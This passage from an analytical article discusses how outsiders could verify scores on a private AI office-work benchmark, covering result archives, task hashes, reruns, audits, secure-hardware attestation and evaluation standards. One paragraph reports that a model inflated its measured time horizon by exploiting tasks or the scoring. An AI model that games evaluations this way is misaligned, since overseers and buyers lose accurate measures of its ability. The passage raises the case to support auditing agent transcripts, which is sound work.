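AA-Briefcase already comes close to the second proposal in one respect, because Anthropic doesn't own the test but included it in its launch table. Anthropic still chose which of the evaluator's results to show.

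For now, it's reasonable to trust Artificial Analysis' scores more than a developer's own, and to trust a 100-point gap between two Anthropic models, which had similar access. A narrow lead over a company that didn't get the same help before launch deserves more caution.

### Checking a test that nobody else can see

The easiest improvement would be for evaluators to keep a dated archive of their results. Artificial Analysis has left its AA-Briefcase launch article unchanged, with "Data as at 18 June 2026" on the charts and a link to the live results. It could also publish and keep a file for every update, listing each model's rating, version, date, settings and three component scores. BenchLM's mistake would then have been easy to find automatically. An archive proves only what the evaluator published on a given day, so it wouldn't reveal a score that was wrong from the start.

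Releasing retired tasks would let outsiders check whether a competent reader would find each hidden requirement in the source files, regrade the models' old deliverables and run the tasks on new models. Artificial Analysis has not retired any AA-Briefcase tasks so far. If it does, releasing a project chosen at random would reveal more about the remaining tasks than releasing ones it dropped for being too easy or faulty. Artificial Analysis could also publish a *hash* of each task and rubric now, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Readers could later compare the hashes with the released files to confirm that these are the tasks the models were given.

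A second evaluator could run the same private tasks. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both already run Harvey's 120 private legal tasks, and Artificial Analysis also runs a private part of Zapier's AutomationBench and Cognition's private coding tasks. In these cases, an organization other than the test's author can produce a score. AA-Briefcase has no such arrangement. A second evaluator could catch mistakes in the setup or the calculations, but if it used the same rubric, it would apply any unfair criteria again. Each additional copy of the tasks also increases the risk of a leak.

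Repeating the test once wouldn't be enough to confirm a small gain. Fable 5.2 passed 4.6 percentage points more of the rubric criteria than Fable 5.1. Suppose that luck changes a model's score on a typical task by 15 points, as in the earlier examples, and that each evaluator runs each model once. The gains they measure would typically differ by:

*15 × √4 ÷ √91 ≈ 3.1 points*

The 4 is there because chance affects the score of each of the four separate runs. Two standard errors are therefore about 6.3 points, so the second evaluator could find anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 11 without contradicting the first. If both evaluators ran each task five times with each model, the range would narrow to a gain of about 2 to 7 points. At $20 per task, those runs would cost each evaluator about $18,000.

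An audit of task quality looks for faults that a rerun would repeat. Public benchmarks often need such faults fixed. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated checking programs, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed instructions and environments in its predecessor. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends treating broken tasks as a standard risk. Broken tasks include those with missing files, ambiguous requests, or criteria that require something not stated in the request.

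The owner of a secret test could let an outside expert inspect a random sample of tasks under a confidentiality agreement. But if 11 of the 91 tasks were faulty, an expert who checked 20 would still miss all 11 about 5% of the time. A clean result would rule out a badly broken test, but about one task in eight could still be faulty. Faulty tasks often affect both models, so they would distort the size of a gain more than its direction.

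The auditor should also read records of what the agents did, because an agent can still score well on a sound task by taking a shortcut. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which at first estimated the model's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes that the model had achieved by exploiting the task or the scoring. Rerunning the same software or checking only the task descriptions would not have revealed these exploits.

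### Proof from secure hardware

All of these methods require trust in a person who has seen the tasks. Secure hardware could reduce the need for that trust by proving that a particular model took a particular test. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip can also sign a report about the software it is running, a step called *remote attestation*.

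Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working prototype:

1. The evaluator and the developer each check the chip's signed report to confirm that the environment is running the agreed software.
2. The evaluator sends its test in encrypted form, and the developer sends its model the same way. Neither can see what the other sent.
3. The environment decrypts both, runs the test and produces a single overall result.
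4. The chip signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the tasks. The statement goes into a public log.
5. A customer who later uses the model in a similar environment can check that it has the same hash as the one that took the test.

The last step would serve the same purpose as a mystery shopper without requiring a second run. The log could also show whether two model generations were tested on exactly the same tasks, which readers of AA-Briefcase currently have to take on trust.

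The prototype is a long way from testing a leading model on office work. It ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 short prompts per benchmark. The environment didn't support graphics processors, so the model ran on an ordinary processor at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics processor. That is about 48 times as much. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but its detailed results show that this is the cost of using an ordinary processor before adding the secure environment, which more than doubles it.)

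Speed is an even bigger obstacle. The prototype generated 1.84 tokens per second. At launch, Fable 5 wrote about 139,000 tokens per AA-Briefcase task. At the prototype's speed, one such task would take 21 hours and all 91 would take about 80 days. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics processors to reduce the cost to about five times that of normal use, but secure environments didn't yet support models that need several of these processors.

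The researchers also compressed the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. They attribute the gap to the compression and a difference in how much text the model could take in. The 7.5-point loss is larger than Fable 5.2's gain on the AA-Briefcase rubric, so a proof about a compressed model would be weak evidence about the one customers use.

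When fallback is enabled on AA-Briefcase, one score can come from two or three models, so the statement would need a hash for each. An Elo rating also depends on other models' deliverables and on the statistical fit, so a proof about one run couldn't establish it. The rubric pass rate would be easier to certify, provided the judges also ran in the secure environment. Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot suggests that developers are willing to try such methods.

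Even a perfect proof could establish only that a certain model scored 61.5% on a certain set of files. It couldn't show that the files resemble office work, that the judges were right, or that the developer hadn't trained on similar tasks. Someone could also repeat the test and publish only the best result, unless every run has to be logged. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the strength of such a proof depends on the particular secure environment, an up-to-date list of approved software, and trust in the chip maker's system for signing reports. Running the test on several makers' hardware would help readers who distrust one of them, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the tasks.

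### What standards and laws require

Several bodies have published guidance for outside evaluators, though most of it doesn't cover tests like AA-Briefcase. In July 2026, nine countries and the European Union issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It excludes both the interpretation of results and tests of agents on long tasks, the two things a reader of AA-Briefcase most needs help with. It refers evaluators of agents to other documents, including guidance from the US standards agency NIST.

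Two of its recommendations still apply. The first is to always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders when comparing models, though prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. BenchLM's comparison of a July rating with a v1.1 rating doesn't meet this standard, because the pairwise judges changed in between. The second is to check automated grades against human judgments on a representative sample, which the Network considers one of the most important steps when replacing human graders. Artificial Analysis doesn't report such a check in its methodology for AA-Briefcase. This seems to be the methodology's clearest shortfall, and Artificial Analysis could fix it without revealing any tasks.

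OpenAI's playbook covers agents and has a more specific list of what a report should include:

| Item on OpenAI's list | What Artificial Analysis publishes for AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|
| The claim | A comparison of models under the same conditions |
| Content of the test | Four fields, the kinds of source files and a public sample project |
| The tested system | Model, harness, tools and usually the effort setting and fallback |
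| Budget | 500 turns, one attempt, and average cost and time per task |
| How the setup draws out the model's ability | Full prompts and the code of the harness |
| Checks on validity | Types of failure at launch, but no figures on broken tasks, shortcuts or contamination |

By this list, AA-Briefcase is better documented than one might expect of a private benchmark. The main gap is in the validity checks, which are also the hardest for outsiders to do.

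OpenAI wrote the list and has an obvious commercial interest in one of its recommendations. It asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to include at least one run in Codex, its own product. The request also has a fair technical reason, since a basic harness can make a model look weaker than it is. For comparisons between companies, OpenAI accepts any shared harness but offers Codex as an example. A neutral harness such as Stirrup seems a better choice, even if it suits no model perfectly.

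The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. The institute also allows what the UK AI Security Institute summarizes as "selective disclosure", which means withholding sensitive material to prevent misuse and contamination. Most of the examples involve dangerous material, such as data on chemical weapons or hacking. A secret market overview isn't dangerous, so only the concern about contamination applies, and it doesn't justify withholding the terms of early access or the results of a grading check.

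Formal audit duties mostly concern safety. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, has a chapter on safety and security. The Network notes that the evaluations this chapter calls for must measure what they are supposed to, apply beyond the test and be reproducible. A buyer would want the same qualities in an office-work score, but the chapter covers severe risks, so it doesn't require anyone to prove that a new model writes better financial reports.

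Industry practice has the same focus on safety. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about critical safety capabilities and protections, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines them in nearly the same terms. An assessor hired under such a program might test whether a model can help someone make a weapon without checking the launch page's claims about spreadsheets.

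Ordinary laws against misleading advertising apply to those claims, but they don't require anyone to check a score before publishing it. A regulator investigating a disputed gain on AA-Briefcase would still need Artificial Analysis to hand over the tasks.
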